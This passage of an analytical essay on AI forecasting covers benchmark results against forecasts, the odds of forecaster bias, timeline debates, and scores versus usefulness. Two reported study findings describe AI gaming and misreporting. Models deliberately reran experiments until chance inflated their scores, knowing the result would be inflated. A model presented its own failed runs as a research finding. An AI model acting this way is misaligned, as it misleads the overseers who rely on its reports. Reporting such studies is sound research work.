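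Superforecasters also seem willing to revise their forecasts when the evidence is specific. Soon after GPT-5's release, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 10 superforecasters and 8 people experienced in AI research or forecasting how likely it was that the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029. The superforecasters' median was 8% and the experts' was 20%. When told to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters answered 18% and the experts 20.5%. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but the superforecasters' errors seem to come more from low initial estimates than from unwillingness to update.

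Developers' training for the tests does not seem to be the main reason results beat forecasts. If it were, results should have beaten forecasts by most on the tests companies care about most, such as SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic often lists that benchmark first when announcing a model, and according to Epoch AI, some people's job is to raise scores on it. But it was the only benchmark in the AI Digest survey where the result fell short of the median forecast. Some of the biggest surprises were in revenue and unsolved mathematics, which no company can prepare for by practising a fixed set of questions.

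The evidence better supports a milder version of the idea, that models got better at whole classes of checkable work and not just at particular tests. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning therefore works well. A forecaster might do well to ask how easily someone can check the results of a task before deciding which trend applies to it.

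The forecasting misses that people discuss are the most surprising ones. After ChatGPT had stunned the press, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* went back to the 2016 researcher survey, and its verdict on all 32 milestones was "just right". The Metaculus analysis that Open Philanthropy published found no overall bias, but only because forecasters' underestimates of benchmark scores offset their overestimates of computing power, counts of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The benchmarks alone therefore give a one-sided picture of the forecasters' record. Todd adds that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and they were right.

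Selection can't be the full explanation, however. The questions in the 2021 contest and the AI Digest survey were fixed in advance, and most of the benchmark results still exceeded the median forecasts.

### A small update

How much should the AI Digest survey change anyone's mind about bias? Four of its five benchmark results exceeded the median forecast. Suppose that results exceed an unbiased median half the time and a biased one 80% of the time. If the five results are independent, the probability of exactly four successes is

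unbiased: 5 × 0.5⁴ × 0.5 = 0.156

biased: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410.

The evidence therefore favours bias by about 2.6 to 1 (0.410/0.156). Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of bias at 72%.

But benchmark results tend to move together, and if the correlation is moderate, five of them provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Raising the ratio to the power of 2/5 roughly corrects for this and gives about 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance of bias.

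| Results above the median | Odds of bias, five independent tests | Odds of bias, about two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 10.5 to 1 for | 2.6 to 1 for |
| 4 of 5 | 2.6 to 1 for | 1.5 to 1 for |
| 3 of 5 | 1.5 to 1 against | 1.2 to 1 against |

Even these figures overstate the evidence for bias, because they assume the 80% rate that the survey produced, and no other rate would fit the results better. If every rate between 50% and 100% is considered equally likely under bias, the ratio falls from 2.6 to 1 to 1.9 to 1. The count also depends on a narrow margin. The best FrontierMath score beat the median by 0.7 points, or about two problems, and if models had failed those two, the evidence would have pointed slightly against bias.

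Results from different years are more informative, because one lucky or unlucky year can't produce all of them. Most of the benchmark results also exceeded the medians in the first year of the 2021 contest and in the 2022 tournament. If we treat each of the three projects as a single test, each favours bias by 1.6 to 1 (0.8/0.5), and together they favour it by 4.1 to 1. The combined ratio is somewhat too high, because the contest and the tournament both used MATH and MMLU. The calculation leaves out LEAP because many of its questions are still open.

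### Moving every forecast earlier

If forecasts of AI abilities are usually too low, the simplest remedy is to move them all earlier. Cotra's experience supports doing so. In January 2026, the trend since 2019 implied a 50% time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued. Less than two months later, she thought even that was too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She then guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it, which would make her January increase far too small.

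The counterargument is that informed forecasters who looked only one year ahead were already nearly right. Suppose someone had increased every gain expected in the AI Digest medians by half, in log-odds. The table leaves out RE-Bench because its scores aren't percentages.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Forecast with 50% more gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 95% | 80.9% |
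| Cybench | 62% | 74% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 76% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 79% | 40.7% |

The correction would have helped on Cybench and OSWorld, but the average error would have grown from 10 points to 16. Nearly all of the added error comes from FrontierMath, where the starting score was 2%. Measuring the gain from the 24% that respondents saw after OpenAI announced o3 gives a corrected forecast of 49% and reduces the average error to 8.5 points. The correction would therefore have made the forecasts much worse or slightly better, depending on the starting score used for FrontierMath.

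The right correction also depends on whose forecast it is. The superforecasters of 2022 needed a large correction towards faster progress, while company leaders needed one towards slower progress. Forecasters who have already adjusted for past errors would be adjusting twice if they applied the correction again. Todd says that by the end of 2025 forecasters had fixed both mistakes, expecting a slowdown and doing the arithmetic in points, and that forecasts since then have been more accurate. Fixing known mistakes seems safer than adding a blanket allowance for bias, because a forecaster can check whether a growth rate is out of date but can't easily check whether an allowance is the right size.

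When the cause is unclear, forecasters risk less by widening the upper end of their range than by moving the median. Cotra gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours. If she had kept her median at 24 hours but raised that threshold to about 80, a result of 100 hours would still have been surprising, but much less so.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

Planners would most like to check forecasts about the distant future, but nobody can check them yet. The 2022 tournament aimed partly to find out whether accuracy on short-term questions could indicate which long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the first 38 settled questions and compared the groups' beliefs about catastrophe and extinction by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these beliefs were all close to zero, and none was statistically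 significant.

The test was weak because few of the questions were about AI and luck probably determined much of the ranking. It could easily have missed a real connection between how well people forecast AI and their views on AI risk.

There is also evidence that people's long-range beliefs don't follow from their nearer ones. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts tournament forecasts of nearer quantities into an Epoch AI model of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is roughly AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. The model gives a 53% chance of it by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Either the participants would have rejected the model or they had never worked out what their forecasts implied. Both are plausible, and in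 either case, showing that their near-term forecasts were too low doesn't tell us how far their long-range ones should move.

METR's small pilot found the same kind of gap. When asked to suppose that AI could do month-long research projects, experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about faster progress, but they still disagreed about what it would do to the world. The experts' median was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5% for all of them. The gap remained even when they supposed that progress had tripled or sped up tenfold. Many superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would get in the way of such events, and benchmark scores can't confirm or refute that view.

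### Erdil and Patel

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation of work around 2040. Epoch AI cites him as an example of someone whose date is late because he doubts what benchmark scores mean, rather than because he expects low scores.

In a November 2026 discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the two agreed on more than expected. They mainly disagree about whether better AI can keep improving AI by a huge factor while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research and thinks this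 is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do will then disappear quickly.

The next few years will provide more evidence about this dispute than past benchmark scores do. If the explosion happens by 2029, that will favour Kokotajlo's view by at least 2.5 to 1; if not, Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1. Erdil has also made predictions for 2027 that are easier to check: AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The video game prediction looks less daring than it sounds, because Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

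Patel's forecast has moved much closer to Kokotajlo's. Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason is progress in mathematics, where models went from failing school-level problems to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in about two years.

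The argument depends on what kind of thinking AI research requires. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that models prove theorems but have shown little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium problem without doing either, and that AI companies need new theories even less than mathematicians do. A company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient, which it can find out by trying it, and many advances have come from combining existing ideas. Patel says researchers had the main components of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, about two years before anyone combined them.

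This is a serious argument, but experiments are harder to check than proofs. Software can check a proof cheaply and reject it if one step is wrong. A training run is expensive, its result varies by chance, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Models that keep searching until something passes the check will find real proofs in mathematics, but in machine learning they may find runs that succeeded by chance.

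In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, and Sol apparently did this by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the result. Newer models that seemed to remember the human paper did better but still fell short of the human method.

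Those results count against Patel's shortest estimate, that AI might match the best researchers within months. They count less against "a couple of years", since Owen and Bye note that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. The comparison was also hard, because Owen and Bye chose a human method that had worked well enough to publish. Most human researchers given the same budget and one attempt would probably have failed to match it too.

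### Scores and usefulness

A model can beat every benchmark forecast and still do less useful work than people expected. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave leading models real tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the work by the standards they apply to staff. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but the work on every task would still have needed revision if an employee had handed it in. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

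Partial success is much less useful than it sounds when a job needs everything to be right. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it succeeds 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how usefulness can lag behind scores for years and then catch up quickly. Hong and colleagues have already seen this happen with making basic charts, a job they dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right first time.

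Naam thinks the lag is large and growing. By Naam's figures, benchmark trends implied an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, while OpenAI's data on its own research work implied about 12 minutes. The comparison includes no equivalent data from Anthropic, and its conversions are rough. But even if they are off by a factor of ten, an employer who took the benchmark figure literally would expect far too much of the models.

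AI revenue in 2025 was about twice what AI Digest respondents expected, so benchmark scores aren't the only results that have surprised people. High revenue doesn't mean that models can work unsupervised, since a tool can be worth a lot of money even when a person has to check everything it produces. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still argues that current models can't automate white-collar work because they lack basic abilities to learn. The forecasts made so far suggest treating usefulness as several separate quantities. Spending on AI has grown faster than forecasters expected, AI's effect on GDP and employment has been about as small as they expected, and models still can't do most whole jobs unsupervised.

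### Skill at politics

Many of the people with the best records of forecasting AI earned them by trusting trends even when the implications sounded like science fiction. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that this advantage won't carry over to the questions that will matter next, such as whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash. Forecasters have no steady trend to extrapolate for either question.

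Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that reason by writing notes to themselves, AI agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. Kokotajlo's political and cultural predictions were much less accurate. They included a surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifts people's political views, and an internet split into ideological camps. Kokotajlo has since said that the first two were mostly wrong.

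One person's hits and misses, tallied afterwards, are modest evidence, and AI's power to persuade is partly a technical matter. But the AI Digest survey supports the same conclusion, since respondents came close on most benchmarks but expected more than three times as much public concern about technology as Gallup found. Nardo also thinks it is telling that *AI 2027*, which a whole team wrote about the next two years, is vaguer than the story Kokotajlo wrote alone over a weekend about the next five. That may just mean that Kokotajlo has become better at admitting uncertainty.

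If Nardo is right, superforecasters are the obvious people to ask about politics because of their geopolitical records. But those records come from years when AI hardly affected politics. If AI starts to change politics quickly, a habit of expecting little change could lead to wrong forecasts there, as it did on the 2022 benchmarks.
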